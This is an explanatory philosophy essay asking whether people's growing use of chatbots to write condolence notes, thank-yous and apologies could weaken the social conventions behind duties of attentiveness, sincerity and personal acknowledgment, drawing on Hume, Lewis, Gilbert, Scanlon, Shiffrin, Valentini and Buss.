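# Could widespread AI use change the social conventions that duties rest on?

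## Conventions, duties and messages written by AI

People fulfil many everyday duties in customary ways. They say thank you for presents, apologise when they have done harm, and write to or visit the family when a friend dies. These customs are social conventions, patterns of behaviour that people keep up because they expect one another to, although another pattern might have worked as well. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century over how much of morality rests on such conventions. The argument now matters in practice because chatbots can write the thanks, apology or condolences for the person who is supposed to offer them.

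Suppose a woman's father dies and an old friend sends her a kind note that mentions his garden. She keeps it in a drawer. A month later she learns that the friend typed the name and the garden into a chatbot and copied out what it wrote. She is hurt, but working out what she could fairly complain about takes some care.

Whether the friend did his duty depends on what he owed her. The note was enough if he owed her only a sign that he knew of the death and wished her well, but he fell short if he owed her a quarter of an hour of thinking about her and her father, because he did not spend that time. If he told her in the note that he had been thinking of her all week when he had not, he would be at fault for telling her something false, whoever drafted the sentence.

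He may have owed her some of this only because their friends customarily write such notes themselves. In a town where everyone left condolences to the parish clerk, a note in someone else's words might offend nobody. Custom probably does not explain everything he owed her, though, because a friend who did not care about the death would presumably hurt her in that town too.

His note worked for a month because she assumed that notes are written by the people who sign them. If most people used chatbots to write such notes, and knew that others did too, nobody could assume this. The duty to write one's own note might then lapse, or it might remain even though nearly everyone breached it.

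Cases like this one have already occurred. *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* (Weirich, 2023) discusses a letter, written by ChatGPT, that Vanderbilt University sent to its students after the shooting at Michigan State University. This is a weaker case than a note between friends, since few readers suppose that an official letter to thousands of students expresses one person's feelings. By November 2026, people were also using AI for more intimate messages. The Associated Press' *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (2026) covers birthday tributes, love letters, breakup texts and wedding vows, along with the guilt that some people feel about using AI to write them.

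### From two rowers to a definition

Driving on the right is a convention among Americans, but eating and sleeping are not conventions, even though everyone does them. Agreement can't be what makes the difference, though it is the obvious explanation, because most conventions have no identifiable agreement behind them and some could not have had one. Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea that speechless elders once met and settled on the word "cow", which would have required them to have a language already.

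David Hume answered this in his *Treatise of Human Nature* with the example of two men in a rowing boat. The boat moves properly only if they pull together, yet they exchange no promises and may not even discuss the pace. As Lepore and Stone explain in *David Lewis on Convention*, it hardly matters, within limits, how fast the men row. Each adjusts slightly to the other until their strokes match, and by then each keeps a certain time because he expects the other to keep it. If one man stops rowing, the other no longer has a reason to keep time. Hume took a convention to be a shared sense of common interest, which each person feels, notices in the others and acts on.

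Hume thought that property and promising arose in the way this example illustrates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he held that the obligation to keep a promise makes sense only where people already share a convention that certain words express a resolution and expose the speaker to a penalty for going back on it.

The American philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's sketch into an exact definition in his book *Convention* (1969), using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He began with coordination problems, in which people's interests largely coincide and there are at least two ways for them to fit their actions together. For example, two neighbours meet on a path, and each can either greet and answer aloud or bow in silence. Let 1 stand for a greeting that goes smoothly and 0 for one that goes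 wrong, with the first neighbour's result first.

| | Second neighbour speaks | Second neighbour bows |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour speaks | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First neighbour bows | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each neighbour does best to do what they expect the other to do, whether that is speaking or bowing. Speaking together and bowing together are therefore both Nash equilibria, combinations of actions in which nobody could do better by changing only their own action. Nothing in the table favours either equilibrium, so only the neighbours' expectations of each other can determine which one they reach.

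Now take a whole village in which such meetings happen every day and people answer greetings aloud. Under Lewis's definition this regularity is a convention if five things are true:

1. Everyone in the village answers aloud.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to answer aloud.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. No villager secretly enjoys the misfires.
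4. Everyone prefers that everyone answer aloud, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that everyone bow in silence, provided that at least all but one did. (Nobody can do both at the same meeting.)

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means, roughly, that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth condition is stronger than a Nash equilibrium requires. A villager wants to conform herself, given that the others do, and she also wants the last straggler to conform. The fifth condition is what people mean when they call a convention arbitrary.

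These conditions can fail separately. If most of the bereaved woman's friends secretly used chatbots to write their condolences, they would no longer conform to the custom of writing one's own, but everyone would still expect everyone else to conform, and the custom would appear intact until people found out.

Lewis's account also explains how a convention can start without people meeting to agree on it. When people first face a coordination problem, they do whatever occurs to them, and this sometimes works because people think alike. A success sets a precedent, and Lepore and Stone note that after enough successes, people have the mutual expectations that make up a convention.

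Nearly every clause has its critics, and two of their objections bear on thanks and condolence. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe, as a point of religion, that their language is the only possible one. Their words are conventional all the same, he argued, so people can follow a convention without knowing that there is an alternative. Someone who cannot imagine a decent condolence except in the mourner's friend's own words may be in that position. (Or may simply be right; a strong conviction that nothing else would do is poor evidence either way.)

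Margaret Gilbert objects to Lewis's account of convention with the example of a circle of friends who have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though hardly anyone still sends them. Lewis has to deny that this convention exists, because even the final version of his account allows only for exceptions, not for general neglect. Gilbert finds this unintuitive and thinks he left out the essential part, that people *should* send the note. If chatbots wrote most thank-you letters, the convention of writing one's own would have ended on Lewis's account, while on Gilbert's it might continue, though widely broken. Most of this disagreement disappears once the behaviour and the requirement have different names. A convention is then a regularity that people in a group follow because they expect the others to follow it, where another regularity could have served, and the "should"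 that remains when most people stop following it is a social norm.

### Habits, norms and moral duties

Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a regular behaviour but not a convention, because people do it out of habit and not because their neighbours do. The same act can be a convention for one person and something else for another. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, gives the example of a very religious man who wears a skullcap as part of his compact with God. He would wear it even if nobody else did, so he is not following a convention, though another man who wears one might be.

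A social norm is a requirement that enough people in a group accept as binding and are ready to enforce by criticism. In Bicchieri's theory, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform to it provided they hold both empirical and normative expectations. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people will do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do.

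Normative expectations can differ widely from a person's own opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Because of such misjudgments, a group can keep obeying a norm that few of its members privately endorse. The friend with the chatbot may likewise have hidden his method only because he guessed wrongly what others would think of it.

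Conventions and norms also differ in who suffers when someone breaks them. A stranger who bows where everyone shakes hands embarrasses himself. In Bicchieri's model, his payoff falls from 1 to 0, while everyone else's falls from 1 to 1 − ε, with ε close to zero. Nobody has much reason to punish him, although many such strangers would spoil the custom for everyone. Norms arise where interests conflict. Bicchieri models the norms that help a group as a prisoner's dilemma, which fits letters of condolence fairly well. Suppose each of two friends would most like to receive a thoughtful letter in his own bad times and never have to write one. His second choice is that both write, his third is that neither does, and his last is to write and get nothing back. Whatever the other does, each does better by not writing. So neither writes, and both get their third choice instead of their second.

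A norm changes how the friends rank the outcomes. Once they expect letters of each other, and expect blame for failing to write, receiving a letter without writing one falls from first to third, and writing when the other writes becomes the best outcome. There are now two stable states: both write, or neither does. The model is incomplete, since hardly anyone writes to the bereaved to build up credit, but it helps explain why the woman's complaint is about more than etiquette. Her friend's shortcut deprived her of something, and others in their circle would probably take her side. A norm applies here, even if the details (a card or a letter, this week or next) are conventions.

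Lewis expected conventions to become norms as a matter of course. Someone who breaks a convention acts against his own preferences as well as other people's, so others will tend to reproach or distrust him. Gilbert accepted that this may often happen but denied that it must.

Bicchieri holds that moral duties, unlike social norms, are unconditional. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm, but a soldier who murders prisoners cannot excuse himself by pointing out that the rest of his unit did it. She concedes that the line may not be sharp, and some duties do seem to fall on both sides of it. The duty not to endanger other people on the road holds everywhere, but in France it requires keeping to the right and in Japan to the left. The duty to keep a promise, on Hume's account, depends on convention more deeply, because without the convention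 there would be no promise to keep. Both are convention-dependent duties, meaning moral duties that would lapse or change in content if the convention behind them lapsed or changed. Philosophers dispute whether such duties get their force from the convention itself or from independent reasons such as safety.

### Three duties, and the machine in between

Three everyday duties may plausibly depend on convention in this way. Attentiveness is the duty to actually pay attention when people speak or write, by listening, reading to the end and answering the point they made. Sincerity is the duty to mean what one says, about feelings and intentions as well as facts. Personal acknowledgment is the duty to thank people, apologise, or offer condolences or congratulations oneself rather than through a stand-in. Custom visibly shapes the outward form of all three. Bicchieri observes that people learn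 when and how to greet others and what to say at a funeral, and afterwards conform more or less automatically.

A person can fulfil one of these duties without fulfilling the other. If the friend had read the chatbot's draft slowly and found that it expressed just what he felt, he could send it sincerely, but the woman might still think that he had not offered her condolences himself. A man who listens to a colleague for an hour and then sends an empty compliment has been attentive but not sincere.

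Communication researchers call what the friend did AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined the term in their 2020 paper *AI-Mediated Communication* as communication between people in which a computer system acts for one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve that person's aims. This excludes a widower talking to a chatbot about his grief, because the chatbot isn't replying on another person's behalf. The paper also excludes algorithms that rank posts in a news feed or filter email.

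The remaining cases still range from trivial to drastic, and Hancock and his co-authors sort them along several dimensions. Magnitude is how much the system changes, from correcting a spelling to writing a whole new message. Autonomy is how far it works without supervision. A person keeps most of the control when picking one of three suggested replies in Gmail, but very little when software sends personalised birthday wishes unprompted, and then it is hard to say who is congratulating the recipient. The goal also varies, since a system may polish a message to make its sender seem attractive, trustworthy or funny, whether or not the sender is. The medium may be text, sound or video. Finally, the system may serve the receiver, for instance by picking out emotion or signs of lying in what the other person says, which affects attentiveness more than sincerity.

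When Hancock and colleagues were writing, the familiar example of AI-written messages was the suggested reply, such as "sounds great!" In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, including many who have never asked a chatbot to write to a friend.

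## Why a convention can create a moral duty

Philosophers have studied the link between convention and duty most closely in promises. Suppose the friend who sent the condolence note had also promised in it to visit on Sunday. He had been free to spend Sunday as he liked, but just by writing that line he gave himself a duty to visit. Hume found this so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ.

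In *Promising*, T. M. Scanlon (1998) describes two main ways of explaining the duty to keep a promise. Many philosophers say that promising is a social practice, and that people must follow its rules because the practice is useful or because fairness demands it. Others hold that someone who breaks a promise directly wrongs the person they let down. A duty not to let someone down might outlast the practice, but a duty to follow its rules hardly could.

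### Promises as moves in a game

Hume thought that promises depend on convention, so people who had never lived in society could not make them, even if they could read one another's minds. In his view, nobody is naturally inclined to keep promises as such, in the way a father is naturally inclined to look after his children. People start keeping their word because each sees that everyone gains when people can rely on what others say, and they come to approve of it morally only later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) interprets Hume as saying that promises bind through the same moral sentiments as other duties.

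In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), the American political philosopher John Rawls explained more exactly how an act can depend on a practice. He distinguished rules that only sum up experience from rules that define a practice. Advice on clear writing sums up experience, and a person can write clearly without having heard it. But when rules define a practice, certain acts are possible only within it. A woman alone in a field who hits a ball a long way and runs in a circle has not hit a home run, because she is not playing baseball. Rawls thought that, in the same way, people can make promises only where the practice of promising exists.

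This does not yet explain why anyone must keep a promise, since nobody has a moral duty to hit home runs. Rawls supplied the missing argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person must do her part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.
2. Promising is an institution whose central rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in suitable circumstances does X, unless a recognised excuse applies.
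3. Someone who makes a promise uses this institution for her own purposes.
4. So if the institution is just, she must keep the promise. Otherwise she free-rides on the people who keep theirs.

Scanlon objected that this argument misidentifies the victim. If the friend stays at home on Sunday, he may slightly damage the practice of promising, and so harm everyone who uses it. But the woman who waited at home for him has a complaint that the general public does not have.

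### Expectations, and the words that raise them

Scanlon's own explanation leaves the practice out. Under his Principle F, the friend must visit on Sunday if six things are true:

1. He deliberately leads her to expect that he will come.
2. He knows that she wants to be sure of it.
3. He is trying to make her sure, and has good reason to think he has succeeded.
4. She knows that he has these beliefs and intentions.
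5. He intends her to know this, and knows that she does.
6. She knows that he has this further knowledge and intention.

He may then stay away only if she releases him or he has a special justification. Scanlon defends the principle by arguing that people have stronger reasons to want not to be deceived than others have to deceive them. No item on the list refers to a custom.

Kolodny and Wallace (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*, reply that promises raise expectations only because there is already a social practice in which promisers tend to keep their word and other people expect them to. They also accuse Scanlon of arguing in a circle. The obvious reason for the woman to expect her friend on Sunday is that his promise has given him a duty to come, and he is a man who does his duty. But under Principle F, he has no such duty until she expects him.

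The practice of promising avoids the circularity because, where most people who say "I promise" do what they said, she has reason to expect him to do the same before anyone mentions duty. Kolodny and Wallace therefore use the practice to explain how promising gets started and part of why promises bind, and they use a principle like Scanlon's to explain why the friend wrongs this woman in particular.

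The Profligate Pal, a case Scanlon discusses, is a problem for any account built on expectations. Pal, who has broken many promises, asks for a loan and sincerely promises to repay it. Lender hands over the money without expecting to see it again. Under Principle F, the promise does not bind Pal, because he has raised no expectation of repayment. Scanlon admits that this sounds wrong and suggests that Pal owes the money for another reason, such as gratitude.

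Seana Shiffrin finds this unconvincing in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (2007). People do not normally show gratitude for a gift by giving it back, and Lender may have made clear that the money is a loan. She adds that if promises bound only those whom others believed, a person with a bad record could never make a binding promise, and so could never show that he had changed. In her view, Pal must repay simply because he promised to. If a promise can bind without being believed, the charge of circularity no longer applies either.

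If the convention of promising weakened enough, everyone would be in Pal's position. People would still make promises, some of them sincerely, but nobody would count on them. Those promises would create no duties on Scanlon's principle, but on Shiffrin's account they would bind as before.

### Two friends who cannot promise

Shiffrin thinks philosophers were wrong to start from promises between strangers, who need some substitute for trust. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* (2014) similarly criticizes the conventionalist tradition. Promises are common within families, and small children constantly ask their parents for them and remember them, even though they mostly trust their parents already.

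Her main example concerns two friends, here called Anna and Ben. Anna wants to move to a particular city, but only if Ben moves too. Ben intends to go, but he has other attractive options that Anna lacks, and he will know nearer the time which is best. Suppose neither can make a promise. They can truthfully tell each other what they currently intend, but both know that saying so does not bind them.

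Anna is now in a weak position. She can protect herself by giving up the plan, though the move might have been best for both of them. She can try to win Ben's loyalty with favours, make his other options less attractive, or keep arguing for the city. Friends who treat each other as equals cannot do this for long over things that matter. It also doesn't help much if Ben says more firmly that he intends to go, because he could still change his mind without her agreement. If he promises to go, he gives her the decision. He must then go unless she releases him, so they can stop discussing it.

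Anna might get the same protection from a duty not to let people down after they have acted on one's stated plans. But Shiffrin doubts that such a duty could exist before people had the power to create duties by saying so. A speaker can cancel it by adding "but don't count on it", and it would be strange if people could cancel a duty this way but not create one.

Her argument can be set out in three steps:

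1. People are capable of close relationships that are at least minimally decent, and this capacity does not itself come from contingent social conventions.
2. They could not conduct such relationships decently without the power to bind themselves to one another.
3. So people have this power, and it does not come from a convention.

Shiffrin grants that custom settles a good deal, including which words, gestures or silences count as a commitment. A critic might accept the second step but conclude only that people ought to set up a practice of promising. Shiffrin resists this conclusion, but points out that a conventionalist who draws it has given up most of the original position by treating the practice as morally required.

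The first step seems the weakest. A follower of Hume could reply that adults manage decent intimacy only where they have already learned to give and keep their word. Shiffrin openly assumes otherwise, and the example of Anna and Ben, though good, supports only the second step.

### Customs that nobody promised to keep

Most people who write letters of condolence have never promised to. If they have a duty to write, and the duty has something to do with custom, it needs a different explanation. According to the deflationary view, a norm never creates a duty merely by existing:

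1. Whenever people have a duty to do what a norm requires, reasons that do not mention the norm explain it. They would endanger someone by breaking it, for instance, or disappoint a legitimate expectation, or free-ride on other people's efforts.
2. If those reasons fully explain the duty, the norm's existence adds nothing.
3. So the norm by itself creates no duty.

Defenders of this view can accept that norms affect what is safe or fair. Stopping at a red light is safe partly because other drivers follow the rules. But it would be just as safe if everyone stopped out of habit and nobody thought it compulsory, so the safety depends on how drivers behave rather than on a belief that they ought to stop.

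Laura Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, observes that philosophers seldom defend the deflationary view explicitly, though many seem to take it for granted. She attacks its first premise with cases in which the independent reasons do not apply. In one, her German father-in-law stops at a red light in a village late at night, although he can see that there is no car, pedestrian or speed camera nearby. Valentini expects many Germans to say that driving on would have been wrong and most southern Italians to say that it would not, and she accepts that the case gives her only weak support.

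Her other everyday case is stronger. You are camping and go out for the day, leaving your barbecue set beside your tent. The Rossi family in the next tent use it for a feast and put everything back in order, and you never notice. They have harmed nobody and disappointed nobody, yet they seem to have done something slightly wrong. It is hard to blame this on a natural right of property, since a rule allowing neighbours to borrow idle barbecues would be morally acceptable too. If the Rossis did wrong, the reason must involve the property norm that people actually have. (A stubborn deflationist can still say that they took a risk with someone else's things, or that they did nothing wrong at all.)

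Valentini's explanation is the agency-respect view:

1. People have a duty to respect one another's genuine commitments, provided these are morally permissible.
2. A norm exists because enough people are committed to its serving as a standard for everyone's behaviour, so anyone who breaks it fails to respect their commitments.
3. So people have a duty to follow existing norms, when the commitments behind them are genuine and permissible.

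The duty is pro tanto, meaning that weightier considerations can override it. Valentini defines a commitment as a firm intention that helps to make someone the particular person she is, as opposed to a whim. It is genuine if she would stand by it on reflection, even without the threat of sanctions. A slave's devotion to his master's wishes probably fails this test, and a caste system's rules of segregation fail the separate requirement of permissibility. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, a later summary of her theory, Valentini (2024) adds that respecting the commitment must not be too burdensome. The duty is stronger the more central the commitment is to its holders' lives, so swearing in a sacred place is worse than jumping a queue.

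Katharina Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, objects that Valentini has not shown that the general duty in her first premise exists. Suppose a neighbour parades down the street every morning dressed only in the national flag, and has put leaflets through every door asking people to stand to attention as he passes. His conviction is sincere and harmless, and standing still for a moment takes almost no effort. Nieswandt thinks she does not have even a weak duty to do it. If she had a reason to, she would look for it in the neighbour's happiness before his convictions. And if sincere convictions created duties, she cannot see why it would matter whether they were part of a shared custom or held by one eccentric man.

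This is a serious difficulty because Valentini accepts private duties of much the same kind. She thinks a visitor should take off his shoes in the home of someone committed to keeping it clean. She could answer that the neighbour may not impose his ceremony on strangers, just as she says believers may not require everyone to convert. But then the judgment about what is permissible decides the case, and respect for commitments contributes little. Nieswandt makes a similar complaint about how the theory treats burdens. Standing for a national anthem takes no effort, yet a pacifist may find its symbolism very burdensome, and the theory offers no way to tell which kind of burden counts.

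Nieswandt also believes that conventions create duties, so none of this helps the deflationary view. She separates two questions. If someone asks "Why can't I take this bicycle?", "It's hers" is a complete answer, although it only refers him to the rules of property. If he asks why people should have private property at all, the answer has to explain the point of the practice. Similarly, "Why must I write to her myself?" and "Why should we go on writing to each other ourselves?" may have different answers. A person cannot excuse himself from writing merely by showing that this particular letter would do little good.

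### Joint commitments and practices like chess

Gilbert, who used neglected thank-you notes as an objection to Lewis, has an explanation of her own. In "Social Convention Revisited" (2008), Gilbert bases conventions on joint commitment. Two travelling companions who have openly set out together owe it to each other to wait if one falls behind, while two strangers who happen to share a seat on a train do not. Her argument extends this to whole groups:

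1. People are jointly committed to a rule when they have openly shown that they are ready to uphold it together, and all of them know this.
2. The parties to a joint commitment owe it to one another to conform.
3. A social convention is a joint commitment of this kind.
4. So each member of the group owes conformity to all the others, and any of them has the standing to rebuke her if she fails.

Valentini finds Gilbert's account plausible for contracts and perhaps for small groups, but not for a whole society. If someone in a queue accused her of violating a commitment they had all made together, she would not know what commitment was meant. Gilbert's account also implies that a queue-jumper wrongs everyone in the country who believes in queuing, whereas Valentini thinks he wrongs only the people in the queue, because the queuing norm gives rights only to them. The bereaved woman's circle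 of friends is small enough for Gilbert's account to fit, but the account implies that all her friends have the same kind of complaint about the note as she does.

Gilbert also denies that what people owe one another in this sense is in itself a moral requirement. Even members of a criminal gang owe one another conformity to its rules, though morality outweighs that obligation. Her theory therefore explains why people feel entitled to rebuke each other for neglecting a custom, but showing that the neglect was morally wrong requires a further principle.

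Andrei Marmor (1996) argues in *On convention* that Gilbert's appeal to joint acceptance does not explain what reason anyone has to follow a convention. He thinks Lewis does explain this, but only for conventions that solve a coordination problem, which help people get something they would want even without the convention. Two drivers, for example, want to avoid a collision whether or not there is a rule about which side to use. The rules of chess are different, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Marmor's later work, because nobody could want to castle or give checkmate before chess existed. Conventions of this type make up a practice, and they also create its point and the values that people find in it.

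Marmor describes what conventions are, which does not by itself imply a moral duty. Someone who doesn't want to play chess does nothing wrong by not playing. To show that there is a duty, we would also need to assume that people sometimes owe it to each other to take part in a practice, as friends perhaps owe it to each other to take some part in the practices that make up friendship.

### When most people stop upholding the norm

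Few of these philosophers discuss at length what happens when most people in a group no longer follow a norm or blame anyone for breaking it, but their premises imply answers.

| Account | What happens to the duty |
|---|---|
| Hume and Rawls | Ends with the practice |
| Scanlon | Survives in another form |
| Kolodny and Wallace | Weakens gradually |
| Shiffrin | Survives in another form |
| Deflationary view | Depends on the reason behind it |
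| Valentini | Weakens gradually, then ends |
| Gilbert | Ends at once, when people openly give the norm up |
| Marmor | Ends with the practice |

Hume and Rawls held that nobody could make a promise if the practice of promising disappeared, just as nobody could hit a home run if everyone forgot baseball. On Rawls's argument, the duty to keep promises might end somewhat earlier, because a person who breaks her word cannot free-ride on people who have already stopped keeping theirs.

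The duty Scanlon describes would survive as long as people could still assure each other without promising, perhaps by explaining their plans and reasons at length. Kolodny and Wallace's account depends more on the practice of promising. As more people broke their promises, others would be less likely to expect a new promise to be kept, so new promises would create duties less often. A promise that someone had good reason to believe would still bind the person who made it.

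On Shiffrin's view, the duty would survive the loss of the convention, because people in close relationships would need to make binding commitments whatever their customs were. They would lose the familiar words and gestures for making those commitments and would have to work out new ones.

On the deflationary view, what happens to a duty when a convention breaks down depends on the reason behind the duty. If most drivers ignored red lights, someone who stopped at one would protect fewer people and might cause a crash behind her. A duty of fairness would lapse once there was no shared effort left to exploit, but a duty not to deceive would not change. So the friend might no longer have to write his own note, but he would still have to keep false claims out of it.

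Valentini says the most about how norms end. In her theory a norm depends on people's commitments, so a lapse in behaviour is not enough to end it. She imagines villagers who forget to queue for the bus on the morning after a violent attack near their church. The norm still exists, because they would apologise if someone pointed out the lapse. But she thinks no norm requires drivers in Naples to obey traffic signs, so a driver there disrespects nobody by passing a red light on an empty street. People may also follow a rule only because each wrongly thinks the others believe in it, as the landlords did about unmarried couples. In Valentini's later account, such a norm is a kind of illusion, and agency respect gives nobody a duty to keep it up.

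The duty weakens as the norm comes to matter less to its supporters, and it ends when too few of them remain. Valentini also requires that a commitment be robust, so villagers who favour queuing except when they arrive last do not really accept the norm. People who believe in writing their own letters, but stop whenever they are busy, may not really accept that norm either, even if they think they do.

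On Gilbert's account, a convention still binds people who have privately stopped believing in it. Dinner guests who have all stopped sending thank-you notes, for example, may still owe them to one another. Because they took on the commitment together and openly, they presumably have to give it up the same way, and the duty then ends for everyone at once.

Marmor's distinction affects what people lose when they change their customs. Drivers who switch from the left to the right lose nothing lasting after a brief, difficult adjustment. Players who abandon chess for another game may enjoy it just as much, but they lose the particular things that were worth doing in chess. If the custom of writing one's own condolences is more like chess than like driving, a replacement might be good in its own way without doing what the old custom did.

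## Whether attentiveness, sincerity and acknowledgment rest on convention

Some customs of courtesy are more like driving conventions than the rules of chess, because a different custom could serve the same purpose. Hume noticed that a Spanish host leaves his house before his guest, to signify that he leaves the guest master of it, while in other countries the host shows the same regard by leaving last. Spain could adopt the foreign custom with little more than brief confusion. But a country whose hosts had no way of showing regard for guests would lack something, and it is less clear that showing regard is important only because of custom.

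### Respect and the signs of respect

Sarah Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, uses Hume's two hosts in a theory of manners. Buss thinks respect requires more than letting other people's aims limit one's own, for instance by keeping promises and not stealing, which is how most moral philosophers explain it. People must also acknowledge one another's worth directly, and they can do this only by being polite. If everyone said "You are worthy of respect" instead of "please" and "thank you" whenever someone passed the salt, they would still be relying on politeness, just with a new and rather odd phrase.

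She supports this by imagining a community in which nobody ever violates anyone's rights or worries that others will. Its members could still humiliate one another by sneering or by ignoring whoever was speaking, so courtesy would have a point even there. Buss admits that she cannot prove this. Someone who thinks that respect consists entirely of leaving people free to pursue their own aims can reply that the humiliated members have hurt feelings but no moral complaint.

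If Buss is right, the requirement to show respect holds everywhere, and custom settles which acts show it. A group can give almost any act this meaning, but there are limits. Buss notes that until recently a code in India obliged Untouchables to call themselves humble dogs when they addressed Brahmins. Although everyone involved understood the code, she calls it a code of bad manners because it required one group to deny the worth of another.

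Amy Olberding's *It's Not Them, It's You* (2015) gives the usual names for the two layers. Etiquette is the local rules, and manners are the broader values behind them, which many cultures share. The early Confucians had one word, *li*, for both, and made it central to their ethics.

### Whether manners are mere etiquette

Many Western philosophers would find the Confucian emphasis strange. Olberding traces their indifference to the eighteenth century, when Lord Chesterfield's published letters to his son seemed to teach politeness as a means of getting on in society. Samuel Johnson said they taught "the morals of a whore, and the manners of a dancing-master". Rousseau complained that polite customs hid people's characters from one another. On this view, if a woman objects to the way a friend wrote his condolences, his only fault is bad manners.

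The objection has some force against individual rules. The Blog of the APA's *Doing What's Done* (2025) asks why anyone should worry so much about the proper way to pass dishes in a foreign country. It uses "assimilationism" for the view that the answer is a moral one, and attributes that view to Buss and Valentini, among others. But Buss defends courtesy itself, not every rule of table manners, and argues that people cannot opt out of courtesy any more than they can opt out of keeping promises. Other duties often outweigh it, and its rules vary more from place to place than other moral rules do. It is stricter than other moral rules in one respect, because it leaves little room for neutral behaviour. There are countless ways to refrain from killing someone, but only a few polite ways to respond to an outstretched hand.

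Cheshire Calhoun takes a position between Buss and the sceptics. Her main example in *Expecting Common Decency* (Calhoun, 2002) is Scrooge, who pays the wages he agreed to and owes nobody a Christmas greeting. He wrongs no one, yet people rightly think him contemptible. She attributes this to social conventions, which turn some optional kindnesses into expected ones. Opening a door for a stranger whose arms are full is about as easy as tying his shoelace, but people expect only the first. Because opening doors is a convention, everyone knows the help is welcome, whereas the stranger might find it presumptuous if someone tied his shoelace. Conventions also make kindness feel less burdensome. Someone who boards a bus, for example, already expects that she may have to give up her seat.

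She lists birthday cards, congratulations and thanks among such kindnesses, and concludes that common decency is "always a local construction". But she denies that people strictly owe these things to one another. This seems right for an acquaintance, whose silence might disappoint the bereaved woman without wronging her. It seems less right for an old friend, because the bereaved woman could reasonably say that his silence had let *her* down.

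In an earlier essay, Calhoun defined civility as displaying respect, tolerance or consideration through signs the whole society understands. On this definition, a man who steps carefully round his neighbour's lawn while sneering about the "precious grass" respects the neighbour's wishes but is not civil. Love (2017), in *Civility*, objects that this ties civility too closely to the signs a society happens to use. He imagines Mina, who lives in a dictatorship where guests bless the ruler's name on entering a house. She refuses, perhaps because the regime killed her family, and instead bows to her hosts and thanks them. This is rude by the local code, but Love thinks she should be able to explain herself and agree with her hosts on another sign.

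His example shows that two people can sometimes replace a public sign with a private one. A friend who is bad with words could do something similar by telling the bereaved woman that he had asked a chatbot for help. He would be relying on her to accept the substitute, though, whereas people don't have to agree on a customary sign each time they use it.

The friend who hid his use of the chatbot raises a different difficulty, because his note looked respectful for a month. Buss accepts that a polite gesture keeps its meaning as long as nobody sees through it, but she also says that treating someone with respect involves acting *because* of that person's worth. A gesture can therefore follow convention perfectly even when the person making it has very little of that motive. To see what convention contributes to attentiveness, sincerity and acknowledgment, we need to know what each requires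 besides the gesture.

### Attentiveness

One of Buss's examples of disrespect is a person who stares into the middle distance, or inspects her fingernails, whenever someone tries to talk to her. The sociologist Erving Goffman spent much of his career describing the rules such a person breaks. In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), he observed that strangers who pass in the street usually glance at each other just long enough to show they have noticed, and then look away. He called this civil inattention. A long, interested look between strangers would be an intrusion.

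In "Alienation from Interaction" (1957), Goffman argued that people in conversation have a further obligation to be spontaneously absorbed in the talk. This obligation is peculiar because nobody can fulfil it by trying. Someone who concentrates on looking absorbed is thinking about their face, not about what their companion is saying. People can also fail because they are preoccupied with something outside the conversation or keep wondering how it is going. They generally pretend to be involved, and their companions often tactfully let them.

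Custom clearly provides the signs of attention, such as how long to hold someone's gaze and whether it is rude to knit while listening. It also partly determines who must attend to whom, which gives it a larger role than Buss's account might suggest. A train passenger need not listen to the life story of the stranger in the next seat, though in some places he would be expected to. Custom also influences how soon a letter needs an answer and whether a circular needs one.

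But custom cannot make a listener understand what he has heard. When the bereaved woman tells her friend about her father's garden, she wants him to know about it. If he nods at the right moments but takes nothing in, he hasn't given her what she wanted, and this would be true whatever signs of attention their society used. A society could hardly have conversations without any attention, because its members would never learn anything from one another by talking. So the core of the duty doesn't seem conventional, at least where someone speaks to be understood and the other person has agreed to listen.

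Suppose now that she writes to him about the garden, and a chatbot reads her message and sends a warm, relevant answer without his seeing either. The reply takes up what she said, which is strong evidence of attention, yet she has told nobody. The case would be less clear if the chatbot had summarised her message for him and he had thought about the summary. He would know about the garden, but he might have missed what her way of describing it conveyed.

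### Sincerity

In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis used his earlier definition of convention to explain language. He proposed that a population speaks a particular language because it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Speakers try not to utter sentences that are false in it, and hearers tend to believe what they hear. The convention is arbitrary, as his definition requires, because the same people could have been truthful and trusting in another language.

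Lewis considered the objection that truthfulness cannot be a convention because no alternative to it would work. He answered that the convention is truthfulness in a particular language, such as English, and not truthfulness as such. If everyone began to say the opposite of what they believed, and everyone interpreted them accordingly, they would be speaking truthfully in a new language, in which each sentence meant the opposite of what it means in English. By Lewis's definition, then, it is a convention that "I am sorry" expresses regret, but not that people who say it should be sorry, because no other regularity could serve the same purpose.

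This leaves out a great deal of ordinary speech, including jokes, irony and tall stories. Lewis therefore limited the convention to what he called serious communication situations, in which the following are true and both people know it:

1. The speaker knows whether a sentence is true, and the hearer does not.
2. The hearer wants to know.
3. The speaker wants the hearer to know.
4. Neither has an equally strong desire of another kind about whether the speaker utters the sentence.

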